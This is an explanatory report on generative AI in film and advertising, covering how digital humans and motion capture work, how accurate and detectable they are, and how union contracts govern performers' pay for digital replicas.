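# Generative AI in film and advertising video: digital humans, motion capture, dubbing and creative work

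## How films and advertisements are made and who gets paid

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing pictures, sound or text and produces new material from them. Film and advertising producers use it to make video of people without filming them. They also use it for motion capture, which records a performer's movement as data that can drive a digital character. This once required a special suit and studio, but some of it can now be done with an ordinary camera. Producers also use generative AI for dubbing, which replaces the speech in a film with speech in another language. The software can now supply the voice and reshape the actor's mouth to match.

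Each use of generative AI affects particular people among the many who are paid to make a film or advertisement. This section introduces most of them through two invented productions, one scene of a film drama and one 30-second commercial.

### From casting to dubbing

In a flashback to 1985, a woman quarrels with her brother on a crowded railway platform, and he falls onto the track. A 65-year-old star plays the woman throughout the film, including in this scene, where she should look 25.

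A casting director invites actors to audition, often with a video they record at home, and agents negotiate the pay. The woman and her brother are principal actors, performers with individual roles. Background actors, or extras, fill the platform. Stand-ins take the principals' places while the crew sets the lights, and a stunt performer performs the fall.

A production may employ hundreds of people behind the camera. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) lists camera work, sound mixing, production design, costume, lighting and logistics. Most of these workers are paid by the day or the week, so their income, like the actors', depends on the length of the shoot. On this film, the last instant of the fall, with the train coming in, is too dangerous even for the stunt performer, so a motion-capture performer acts it out in a studio, wearing a suit covered with markers. Cameras around the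 room record the markers' movements, and the recording is used to animate a digital figure of the brother. The figure is built from a scan, a recording of the actor's face and body usually made by many cameras at once.

Visual effects (VFX) artists add to or change the footage after the shoot. Some animate the digital brother. Others make the star look forty years younger, turn a hundred extras into six hundred and paint out a modern sign. Compositors then join the layers into one picture. Much of this work is drudgery. Rotoscoping means tracing a figure's outline so that an artist can put something behind it, and at 24 frames a second, a five-second shot has 120 frames to trace. Film-makers began using AI for this job early. Hannan notes in a later part of the same series that the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, released in March 2022, automated rotoscoping with technology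 from the company Runway, months before ChatGPT existed.

Sound editors clean up the dialogue and call actors back to re-record lines drowned out by noise, such as passing trains. Editors can also alter dialogue with AI. For *The Brutalist*, according to Hannan, the editor Dávid Jancsó recorded Hungarian speech in his own voice, and a model from the company Respeecher used the recordings to modify the accents of the two English-speaking leads.

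For release abroad, a translator translates the script, and a dialogue adapter rewrites the translation to match the actors' lip movements. Speakers close their lips to say "p" and "b", and viewers notice when an actor's lips close at the wrong point in the dubbed line. A dubbing director then casts the voices and runs the recording, and dubbing actors speak the lines a few seconds at a time while watching the picture. These steps change only the sound, whereas visual dubbing alters the actors' mouths in the picture to match the new words, which does part of the adapter's job.

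A commercial involves many of the same jobs as a film but is made faster. An advertiser hires an agency, whose writers and art directors devise the spot, and the agency hires a production company to shoot it. In a spot that takes a day to shoot, one actor might run for a train with a cup of coffee while five extras wait behind her, and a narrator reads the last line. Editing, effects and sound follow, and then other versions are made, such as a 15-second cut, one with a French voice, and one with a different price for another region. If a version needs a new line from the actor, she has to be booked again, which is one reason a digital copy of her appeals to advertisers.

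### Session fees, residuals and buyouts

A session fee pays for a day's work. A residual is further pay for reuse of the work, and a buyout is a single payment that covers all use. Under American union rates, two people who worked on the same set can earn very different amounts depending on which of these payments they receive.

SAG-AFTRA (2026), the union of American film, television and radio performers, publishes worked examples of pay for commercials. An on-camera principal performer earns a session fee of $855.20 for one day of work. A year of use on national cable television costs the advertiser $13,500, and the session fee counts towards that sum, so the advertiser then pays another $12,644.80. If the advertiser also buys a year of use on streaming platforms, the performer's total reaches $23,500. Advertisers also pay principals a holding fee of $855.20 every 13 weeks to stay out of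 rivals' commercials, though the price of a year's television or streaming use already includes most of it.

Extras in the same commercial get a buyout, a single payment that covers unlimited use. The rate sheet of the advertising-services company XR lists $466.60 for a general extra. The principal performer ends up with about fifty times as much, and nearly all of the difference comes from payments for reuse. These figures are union minimums. Stars negotiate more, and producers of non-union commercials often pay everyone by buyout.

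Film pay is based more on days worked. From July 2026, the daily minimum is $1,283 for principals and stunt performers and $231 for background actors, according to the *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) from the AMPTP, which bargains for the Hollywood studios. Only principals receive residuals, which come later. SAG-AFTRA explains that residuals begin when a film moves on from its first release in its intended market to other markets. The directors' union, the DGA, traces the system to early television, when reruns became popular. Dubbing actors in many countries have no such system. Studios commonly pay them by the session, the hour or the number of lines, and often acquire the rights to all later use for that payment.

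Suppose the actor playing the brother works at the minimum rate and his part takes three days, which pays $3,849. The producer scans him on the first day and makes the rest of his performance with the digital copy. If he is paid only for the days he attends, he earns $1,283. He loses two thirds of his income from the part but appears on screen for just as long. A sequel could use the same files without calling him in at all. For a hundred extras over the same three days, the wage bill would fall from $69,300 to $23,100.

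The union's 2023 terms, set out in SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, close some of this gap. The producer must estimate in good faith how many days a principal would have worked without the digital copy, and pay the principal for those days. A make-up artist or an electrician who would also have worked on those days gets nothing from this rule. An extra's pay for making the copy also covers its use in the same film, though the producer may not use the copy to avoid hiring the extra.

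In commercials, the session fee is about 6 per cent of what an actor earns from a year on national cable, so using a digital copy of the actor only to shorten the shoot saves the advertiser little on pay. The advertiser would save much more by using a face for which it owed no use fees.

### From digital doubles to the 2023 strikes

Studios had digital doubles long before generative AI. Computer-generated imagery spread from the 1970s, and in 2016 the makers of *Rogue One* brought Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, back to the screen by laying a computer-made face over another actor's. Work of that quality took teams of artists months, so it was largely limited to stars and stunts, but scanning spread more widely. Producers were already making a scan a condition of employment before 2023, and SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) complains that they were "less open about it". In 2023 the writers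 went on strike, followed by the actors, who stayed out for 118 days by SAG-AFTRA's count. AI was only one of the issues, and Los Angeles Times' *What are residuals and how do they work* (2023) describes residuals as a major focus of the strikers' anger. The talks on AI stalled, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, because studios dislike writing rules for technology with no record of use. The actors' settlement, as Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) reported, defined digital replicas and set terms for consent and pay. In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes video from a written description. A producer with such a tool can create a human figure without scanning anyone. Screen Daily reported that SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a four-year agreement in 2026, which deals with that possibility at greater length than the 2023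 settlement.

### Replicas and synthetic performers

A digital human is a realistic computer-generated moving image of a person, whether or not it is modeled on a real one. A digital replica is a digital human or synthetic voice that reproduces an identifiable real performer. A synthetic performer is a digital human made by generative AI that is not meant to depict any identifiable real performer. Speaking of replicas and synthetic performers, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". Unlike a synthetic performer, a replica is based on a particular person who can refuse consent and claim pay.

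Audiences recognize a de-aged star, and by the plain definition her young face is a replica, but the union's terms depend on who did the acting. If she played the flashback herself and artists altered her face, separate consent rules for digital alteration apply, and SAG-AFTRA says that an actor gets no extra pay for a replica in a scene she performed in person. If the producer generates the flashback without her, the replica terms apply in full. Either way, the person most likely to lose work is the young actor whom the producer would otherwise have cast as her younger self.

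A digital face in a crowd scene counts as a replica if the producer's files connect it to an extra who was scanned, even if no viewer would recognise it. *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (Association of Talent Agents, 2026) explains that, since the 2026 agreement, a copy made from footage already shot for the picture counts too. The definition no longer fits when software blends a hundred scans into five hundred faces that match none of the extras. Those figures are closer to synthetic performers, although they are made from scans of real people. Producers must still hire humans up to the contract's coverage limit, which *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026) gives as 85 background actors for a film and 26 for a television programme.

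The savings from replacing extras with AI are easy to exaggerate. Hannan reports that Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, argued in October 2025 that AI extras could save millions of dollars. At the union minimum, a hundred extras cost $23,100 a day, so it takes more than 43 days for their basic wages to pass a million dollars. Costumes, meals, transport and overtime add to the cost, but few dramas use a crowd of that size for nearly that long.

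Tilly Norwood is the best-known invented actress. Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch comedian and technologist, developed the character with her production company Particle6 and its AI offshoot Xicoia (Smith, 2025, *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*). Norwood first appeared in July 2025 in *AI Commissioner*, an AI-generated short film written by ChatGPT, according to Hume (2025) in *Would you watch a film with an AI actor*. The uproar began that September, in the same week that Sora 2 was released, when Van der Velden said in Zurich that talent agencies were in talks about representing the character. Within 48 hours, SAG-AFTRA had declared Norwood "not an actor" and objected that the software behind the character was trained on the work of countless professionals (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026, *Dream Machine*). The British performers' union Equity then objected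 too.

The attention brought Norwood little work. She had no film role before her first was announced in July 2026, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). *Controversial AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the film, *Misaligned*, is being made by the company that created the character.

Norwood fits the definition of a synthetic performer because no one can claim the face as their own. The complaint about training data does not change that, since it concerns thousands of performers and identifies none of them. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) excludes any character whom a live performer voices, so hiring an actor for the dialogue would take Norwood out of the union's category even if a model generated every frame of the face. People generally use the term more loosely and would still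 call the result synthetic.

### What the evidence can settle

Laboratory tests compare a model's output with a known answer, such as the joint positions from a marker suit, or ask people to choose between clips. These tests rank methods well, but researchers pick the clips, which are short, and nobody has to meet a director's demands or a deadline. Producers are mostly the ones who know whether a tool saves time on a real production, because they see the budgets. Their figures compare the actual cost with the estimated cost of a shoot that never took place, and a company that sells AI services has an incentive to make that estimate high.

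Experiments on viewers can isolate a single cause. If researchers show the same clip to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one that AI made it, the difference in their answers comes from the label. Such experiments measure reactions over a few minutes, usually with no ticket to buy. Platform data cover real viewing and spending, but they combine the effect of AI with the effects of the story, price and promotion.

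Job forecasts usually estimate exposure, based on which tasks experts think software could do. Employment records count actual jobs but don't show why the number changed. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, Hannan reports, and production jobs fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026. Those years include both strikes, cutbacks at the streaming companies and the departure of productions to cheaper places. Some unknown part of the fall is due to displacement, the loss of paid work because a machine does the task. Displacement is easier to isolate in a market that adopts AI quickly, because slower causes have less time to act. China's micro-dramas, phone serials with episodes of a minute or two, are such a market, though what happens to very cheap serials may not happen to feature films.

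Surveys reach freelancers, whose losses show up poorly in payroll records because they are offered less work rather than dismissed. A dubbing actor can report that she has lost work, but she can seldom know whether the cause was a voice model, a colleague who charges less or a cancelled series. People who feel wronged are also probably more likely to respond. Contracts and statutes state more exactly what a producer owes, but it takes audits, formal grievances and court cases to find out whether the producer paid.

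## Digital humans: how video of a person is generated and tested

Most current systems that generate video of people are diffusion models. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to real videos and having a neural network estimate the noise. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a clip remains. The person in the clip may look like a particular actor or like no real person, depending on what the user supplies along with a written description.

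### From noise to a moving figure

Raw video contains too many numbers to process directly. Five seconds at 768 by 512 pixels and 24 frames a second contain about 140 million color values. An encoder network compresses the video into a much smaller block of numbers called a latent, and a decoder turns latents back into pictures. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, give the compression ratio of Lightricks' LTX-Video model as 192 to 1, which would reduce the five-second clip to about 740,000 numbers. Each cell of that latent covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames.

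In training, the software mixes the latent of a real clip with noise:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the latent of the clip, and ε is a block of the same size, filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy latent at step t is zₜ. The developers set the values of aₜ in advance so that they fall from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When aₜ is 0.25, zₜ is 0.5 times z₀ plus 0.87 times ε.

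The network receives the noisy latent and estimates the noise in it. The training loss measures the error:

L = E ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The network is f, and c is the material that accompanies the clip, such as a caption. The double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate. E is the average over many clips, steps and samples of noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, L. The estimates improve only as the weights come to encode how arms usually bend and eyes usually close, although the loss has no explicit term for either.

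To generate a clip, the software starts with a random latent and repeatedly estimates its noise and removes part of that noise, often for several dozen steps. The decoder then turns the result into frames.

Many newer systems, including Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo, use flow matching instead. It mixes clip and noise along a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1, and trains a network v to estimate the direction of that line:

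zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

L = E ‖(ε − z₀) − v(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The difference ε − z₀ points from the clip to the noise, so the software generates video by starting at t = 1 and moving the opposite way. A step of size Δ replaces zₜ with zₜ − Δ · v(zₜ, t, c). A straighter path requires fewer steps. Speed varies widely between models. For *DF26*, a test set of generated people speaking (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), each clip took about 33 minutes to generate with Wan 2.2 on one high-end graphics processor. A version of LTX 2.3 that its developers had trained to work in fewer steps took about 3 minutes.

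A producer controls the result through the input c. An encoder turns a text description into lists of numbers, which the network combines with every part of the picture at each step. A reference photograph can go through an encoder in the same way, or the software can use it as the first frame and generate the rest. For audio, a speech model extracts features from each fraction of a second, and the network links them to the frames at the same moment so that the lips close on a "p". Many systems also run the network with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference. This makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but too much exaggeration produces harsh colors and waxy skin.

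Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance, the company that founded TikTok, accepts all of these inputs and generates sound together with the picture. *Seedance 2.0* (De Chen, Liyang Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a user can supply up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. The paper gives extensive test results but no training loss or network design.

### What a real person has to supply

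The digital brother who falls in front of the train in the invented film scene requires the most from a real person. The actor holds a series of expressions while cameras photograph him, and software matches points between the pictures to calculate the surface of his face and body. Artists then add skin, hair and a rig, the set of controls that moves the jaw, brows and limbs. The scan captures only his appearance, so the performance has to come from an animator, a performer in a marker suit or a driving video, which is footage whose movements a model transfers to another figure. Because the digital double has a fixed three-dimensional shape, an artist can turn its head by two degrees without changing anything else.

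Producers can also make a digital replica without a scan, either by training a video model further on footage of one performer or by supplying photographs as references each time they generate a clip. Because neither method requires the performer to be present, it matters that the 2026 union agreement covers copies made from existing footage.

Presenter videos and simple advertisements often use an audio-driven avatar, sold by companies such as Synthesia and HeyGen. To create one, a person typically talks to a camera for a few minutes, though some systems need only one photograph. A voice clone, a speech model that imitates the person's voice, also requires a recording. The advertiser then types a new script, and software generates the speech and the mouth and head movements. In the invented coffee commercial, the actress could announce a different price in each region after a single recording.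 But if the advertiser wants her to run for a train, a recording of her seated at a desk gives the software little information about how she moves.

Generating a figure from a prompt doesn't require filming a particular person, although the model learned from footage of many people. One prompt that Shykula and colleagues used specifies a woman with long, wavy blonde hair, blue eyes, a cream-colored sweater and large hoop earrings. Many women fit that description, and the model can produce a different one each time it starts from new random noise. This hardly matters in a single shot, but it is a problem when the same woman has to appear in several shots of a story.

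### Keeping the same face

Producers usually start by choosing one generated picture of the character. They make more pictures of the character from the side and in other lighting, and use them all as references for every shot. They can also use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, but any error in that frame carries over, and after several clips the face may no longer match the original picture.

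Researchers measure this drift with face-recognition networks, which turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers. If u and v are the lists for two pictures, their similarity is (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means the network gives the two faces almost the same description. The measure covers little beyond the face, so a character can score well even if her earrings change sides or her shoulders get broader. A figure that barely moves also scores well.

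Human raters can take account of the rest of the body. In ByteDance's own tests, raters scored how closely generated people matched the reference material, on a scale from 1 to 5. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored 3.18 with images as the reference and 3.35 with video, compared with 2.55 and 2.50 for Kling 3 Omni, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. When the raters also had a voice to compare, the scores fell to 2.37 and 2.05. The best of these results is only a little above the middle of the scale, even though ByteDance had an incentive to choose a test that suited its product.

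Preserving the starting picture closely can also make the movement worse. When testers supplied a starting picture and a video of the motion to copy, Kling 3 Omni scored 4.31 for preserving the picture and 1.97 for matching the reference video. Seedance 2.0 scored 2.71 and 2.64 on the same measures. Chen and colleagues explain that Kling tends to leave the first frame nearly unchanged and then produce weaker motion.

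### Hands, contact, long takes and small changes

Hands are hard to generate partly because they are small. In a wide shot, a whole hand may fit inside one or two cells of the latent, and the decoder has to reconstruct five fingers from them. Fingers also hide one another and can take a huge number of positions. Contact is difficult too, because a standard video model has no built-in skeletons or solid objects. When the sister grabs her brother's sleeve, the model has only patterns learned from other videos to keep her fingers from sinking into it.

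Chen and colleagues had evaluators rate clips made from text prompts, and these are some of the average scores:

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 (Google) | Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, all prompts | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| Motion: fine hand movement | 3.71 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
| Motion: interaction between similar figures | 3.79 | 3.29 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
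| Motion: coordinated groups | 3.29 | 3.29 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| Motion: emotion and expression | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| Following the prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Sound and picture in sync | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.65 |

Seedance 2.0 no longer handles hands much worse than other movement, and it now handles coordinated groups less well than hands. The category scores move in steps of about a seventh or a fourteenth of a point, which suggests that each is based on only 7 to 14 clips, so small differences between them mean little.

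Long takes require a lot of computation because many video networks compare every cell of the latent with every other. Doubling a clip's length doubles the cells and quadruples the comparisons. Seedance 2.0 generated 4 to 15 seconds at a time. Seedance 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds and can extend the result repeatedly. *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), ByteDance Seed's description of its own product, says characters stay consistent over several minutes. When ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0 on continuing existing footage, colors shifted, and characters went missing or appeared twice.

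A director may also want to keep everything in a take except an actress's glance that comes half a second too late. Such timing is hard to describe in a prompt, and regenerating the clip from new noise can also change her walk, the light and the extras. Editing tools are supposed to change only what the user requests, but in ByteDance's tests all the systems sometimes ignored the requested edit or altered parts of the picture that should have stayed the same. Seedance 2.5 lets users select a section of the clip by its time, which avoids regenerating the whole video (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026).

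### Lip-sync scores, motion scores and public votes

Automatic tests of lip synchrony use a network trained on real speech to turn short pieces of sound and the accompanying mouth movements into lists of numbers. The closer the two lists, the better the score. A generated clip can score better than a real one, since exaggerated mouth movements are easy to match to sound. Fréchet video distance, a common measure for motion, compares statistics from a set of generated videos with those from a set of real ones. It can rank two models, but an editor cannot use it to check whether the arm in a particular shot bends the wrong way.

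Preference votes come closer to an overall judgment. On Arena, a site created by UC Berkeley researchers, visitors see clips from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another has an expected vote share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it. In April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking, 79 points ahead of Veo 3.1, which corresponds to an expected share of about 61 per cent. Seedance's rating was based on 2,702 votes, and Arena marked it as preliminary.

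That lead did not last. Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in the week to 6 September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By mid-November, Seedance 2.0 was sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth, IT之家 reported. Seedance 2.5's lower rank than 2.0 may not be meaningful, since the site treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. The film-maker Junie Lau has said that Seedance 3.0 will follow in late December, but ByteDance had not announced a date as of 1 December, according to TechNode.

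### Whether people can tell

The *DF26* study is the most relevant to digital humans, because every clip shows one person speaking. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and labeled each one real or fake. Each session included five real and five generated clips from this set, mixed with clips from two older collections. Over 232 sessions by an estimated 118 people, participants identified 52.6 per cent of the generated clips. (The counts that Shykula and colleagues give for the individual generators come to slightly less, 588 of 1,151, or 51 per cent.)

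The study's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates its findings. Participants called 24 per cent of the real clips fake, and more than twice that share of the generated clips. The two shares would have been about equal if the generated clips had looked just like real ones. Across both kinds of clip, participants were right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

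Detection rates also differed widely between generators. Participants correctly identified as generated 76.5 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine, 58.5 per cent from Kling 3.0 and 47.5 per cent from Veo 3.1. When LTX 2.3 started from a frame of real video, they identified only 25.2 per cent of its clips. They mistook real footage for generated video at almost exactly the same rate, so a short, silent shot of one person talking can already pass as real.

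People may prefer a generator whose clips are easy to identify as AI-generated. Of the seven generators in the study, Grok Imagine had the highest rating in an August preference ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but its clips were the easiest to identify. LTX 2.3 rated about a hundred points lower, and participants identified only 45.4 per cent of the clips it made from text alone.

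In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, clips made from a still image were easier to identify as generated than clips made from text, but the difference may reflect the models rather than the methods. The image clips came from LTX-Video and the text clips from Google's Veo 3. The 87 participants, none of whom worked in video or AI, judged 36 silent clips of historical, film and nature scenes. They identified 79 per cent of the image clips and 43 per cent of the text clips as generated, and recognized 64 per cent of the real footage. The study used only six clips of each kind, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts. Shykula and colleagues ran each model both from text and from a real frame. Starting from a real frame made clips much harder to identify with LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2, but made little difference with HunyuanVideo.

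A much larger study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), collected three judgments on each of 16,038 generated videos. Reviewers were right in 60.3 per cent of these judgments and in 71.9 per cent of those on real videos, with "uncertain" counted as wrong. The videos show crises rather than performers, but the results are close to those for speakers. Judging still portraits seems at least as hard. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged deliberately difficult pictures, including portraits, with an average accuracy of 54 per cent.

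Audio-driven faces have been easier to spot. The older collections in the *DF26* study include clips from seven audio-driven research systems. Participants identified 71 to 91 per cent of these clips, even though they could not hear whether the lips matched the words. Commercial avatars may be better than these systems.

Software that detects fakes did worse than its earlier scores suggested. Shykula and colleagues measured the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. One detector fell from 94.3 per cent on an older collection to 49.8 per cent on the new one, no better than guessing. Much of the failure came from outdated training examples, because retraining another detector on clips from a single newer generator raised its score above 95 per cent on Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1, though it still scored only about 70 per cent on Kling 3.0.

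All of these viewers knew they were looking for fakes, while most people in a cinema aren't looking for them. But a cinema audience sees the face on a large screen, hears it speak and has two hours to notice that something is wrong.

### From a test clip to a film shot

Shykula and colleagues rejected footage for the *DF26* test if it had more than one detected face or any visible writing. The invented scene on the railway platform would not qualify, because it includes the brother, the crowd and the station sign. These limits make the experiment cleaner but remove much of what makes the scene difficult.

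A film editor also needs the quarrel from several angles, with the same coat buttoned the same way in every shot and the characters looking toward each other. Each shot needs spare frames at both ends so that the editor can adjust the cuts. VFX artists usually want the figures separate from the background so that they can add something between the two, such as a train. Seedance 2.5 offers green-screen editing for this. Resolution is also a limitation, since Seedance 2.0 generated video at up to 720p, about 0.9 million pixels per frame, whereas a 4K cinema frame has about 8.8 million. Enlarging the picture to 4K means inventing most of the detail in the actor's skin.

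ByteDance counts a score of 3 out of 5 as usable, and 85 per cent of Seedance 2.0's text-to-video clips scored at least that for following their prompts. Only 51 per cent scored 4 or more. If a production requires a score of at least 4, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, it needs about two attempts per shot on average. The chance that six shots all succeed at the first attempt is about 2 per cent, without considering whether a character's face stays the same across them.

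## Motion capture from ordinary video: methods and accuracy

Motion capture records the position of each joint in a performer's body and how far it bends, many times a second. In the invented film scene, a marker suit measures this for the brother's fall, but software can now estimate it from ordinary video. Researchers usually compare the estimates with measurements from a marker system. About 83 per cent of the studies covered by *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (2026), a review of medical uses, did so.

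### Markers and sensor suits

In optical capture, the performer wears reflective markers, and technicians measure the positions of the surrounding cameras beforehand. Each camera records a marker as a bright dot. The dot's position in the image defines a straight line from the camera into the room, and the marker lies where the lines from two or more cameras cross. This calculation, called triangulation, still works when an arm hides the marker from some cameras, if at least two cameras still record it.

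Marker systems are accurate to less than a millimeter, according to *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026), but they are expensive, require a special room and can hamper natural movement. Markers also fall off, or the software mixes them up. Repairing a recording by hand can take minutes or hours, according to *MAMMA* (Cuevas-Velasquez, Yiannakidis and colleagues, 2025). Software then calculates a skeleton's joint angles from the markers, and animators transfer the movement to the digital character. This transfer, called retargeting, causes problems when the two bodies differ. If the digital brother has longer legs than the performer, the same hip height and knee angles push his feet through the platform.

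The estimated skeleton is less accurate than the marker positions it is based on. The markers shift as skin slides over bone, and the result also varies with the technician who places them, as *Comparison of lower body joint kinematics during change of direction tasks* points out.

An inertial suit needs no cameras because small sensors on the limbs measure acceleration and rotation. A performer can therefore wear it outdoors, an advantage that Islam, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Multimodal Generative AI with Autoregressive LLMs for Human Motion Understanding and Generation*. However, its position estimates drift, because software calculates position by adding up the sensor readings, and their errors add up too. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 meters per second squared grows to half a meter in ten seconds if nothing corrects it. Researchers also work on keeping the sensors in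 time with one another, as in *A Synchronized Multi-IMU Wearable System for Tracking of Joint-Angles* (2026).

Both methods need someone to perform every movement, including falls. Optical capture also needs technicians to place markers, calibrate cameras and clean up data. Seven people cleaned the marker recordings for the *MAMMA* tests. Animators then retarget the motion and polish the result.

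### From video to a moving skeleton

Markerless capture with several ordinary cameras gives results close to those of the optical method. A neural network finds points such as elbows and ankles in each view, and software triangulates their positions. The software then calculates the joint angles that would put a skeleton's elbows and ankles in those positions, a step animators call inverse kinematics. For movements such as walking, running and squatting, the angles are within about five degrees of those from markers, according to *Marker Data Enhancement for Markerless Motion Capture*. On a straight arm 65 cm long, a five-degree difference at the shoulder moves the wrist by almost 6 cm.

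A single camera shows the line along which each point lies but not how far away the point is, so the software also needs prior information about human bodies. This comes from a parametric body model, a standard digital body that a few dozen numbers can reshape. The most common one, SMPL, has 24 joints and uses one set of numbers for their rotations and another for the body's dimensions, such as height. A neural network estimates these numbers from the picture, and many systems then adjust them until the model's joints line up with the detected points. Meta's SAM 3D Body skips this adjustment, but it lets a user mark where a joint should be and then revises the whole pose (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, *SAM 3D Body*, 2026).

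Next comes depth. Jin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GravHMR*, give the basic relation:

z ≈ f · H / h

A person's distance from the camera is z = fH/h, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels, H is the person's real height, and h is their height in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a man 1.75 meters tall who covers 700 pixels is 5 meters away. If he is really 1.65 meters tall, he is 4.7 meters away, so a 10-centimeter error in his height changes the estimated distance by almost 30 centimeters. The formula fails when his legs are out of the frame. For footage from head-mounted cameras, which often cut people off, Jin and colleagues took the depth from a neural network instead, and the average joint error fell from 205 to 123 mm.

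If the camera moves as well, the software has to separate its movement from the performer's. It works out the camera's path, largely from the background, and combines the two:

W = R · X + T

X is the performer's position relative to the camera, R rotates it to account for the direction the camera points, and T is the camera's position. The result, W, is the performer's position on the set.

*A Diagnostic Study of World-Space Human Recovery Under High Camera Dynamics* (Chien, Chao and Liu, 2026) shows how estimates of dancers' positions and camera movement can conflict in broadcasts of Korean pop groups, where the camera rushes toward the stage. If the dancers' estimated positions imply that the camera came 5 meters closer, but the background implies only 3, combining the two estimates makes a motionless dancer appear to move 2 meters toward the camera. Chien and colleagues estimate the mismatch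 from moments when a dancer's feet are still, and rescale the camera's path to remove it.

The joints still tremble because the software makes little use of neighboring frames when it estimates each one. A smoothing stage adjusts each joint's speed and acceleration to match what another network predicts from the video. In *GravHMR*, this cut jitter on handheld footage by about three quarters but barely changed the joint error, which fell from 155.3 to 154.0 mm. A low joint error therefore doesn't guarantee that a movement looks smooth.

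Feet need separate treatment to stop them sliding. Software detects when a foot is on the ground, pins it there and recalculates the leg so that it reaches the foot. In tests with animated figures, Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan (2011), in *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup*, found that people could notice slides of less than 21 mm in most conditions and always preferred the corrected animation. They preferred a crude fix that lengthened the leg to a more complex one that bent the joints and smoothed the path.

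### How large the errors are

The usual measure is the mean per-joint position error, or MPJPE:

MPJPE = (1/J) · Σⱼ ‖p̂ⱼ − pⱼ‖

J is the number of joints, pⱼ is the true position of joint j, and p̂ⱼ is its estimated position. The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two positions. For a video, researchers also average over the frames.

In an example with three joints, the estimated knee is off by 20, 10 and 20 mm along the three axes, a distance of √(400 + 100 + 400) = 30 mm. The shoulder is off by 0, 30 and 40 mm, a distance of 50 mm, and the wrist by 40, 40 and 70 mm, a distance of 90 mm. The mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) is (30 + 50 + 90) / 3, or about 57 mm. This average doesn't show how large the wrist error is, which matters most if the hand has to hold something.

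A score also depends on how researchers align the two skeletons before measuring. Many align the pelvises, which removes any error in the person's position. *DuoMo* (2026) defines a stricter version that aligns only the first two frames of a 100-frame segment, so any later drift counts as error.

| System | Test footage | Average joint error | What the researchers lined up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues, 16 cameras | One person in a studio | 13 mm | See below |
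| Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues, 32 cameras | A professional couple dancing closely | 18 mm | See below |
| Yang and colleagues, single pictures | RICH (static cameras) | 54 mm | Pelvis |
| Yang and colleagues, single pictures | EMDB (moving handheld camera) | 62 mm | Pelvis |
| Jin and colleagues, one camera | RICH | 109 mm | First two frames |
| Jin and colleagues, one camera | EMDB-2, a part of EMDB | 154 mm | First two frames |
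| Chien and colleagues, one camera | Korean pop broadcasts | 470 mm | First frames |

The studio figures measure disagreement with a Vicon marker system, which has errors of its own. To compare the two systems fairly, Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues put 37 extra markers on each of three people. Neither system used these markers to reconstruct the body. The researchers then used each reconstructed body to predict where the extra markers were. The Vicon method missed by 21.6 mm on average and the markerless one by 22.5 mm. With enough cameras, markers add almost nothing to the accuracy of the reconstructed body, at least for the walking, dancing and basic sports in this small test. The markerless method also took about 26 hours of processing instead of 72, and it works with four iPhones.

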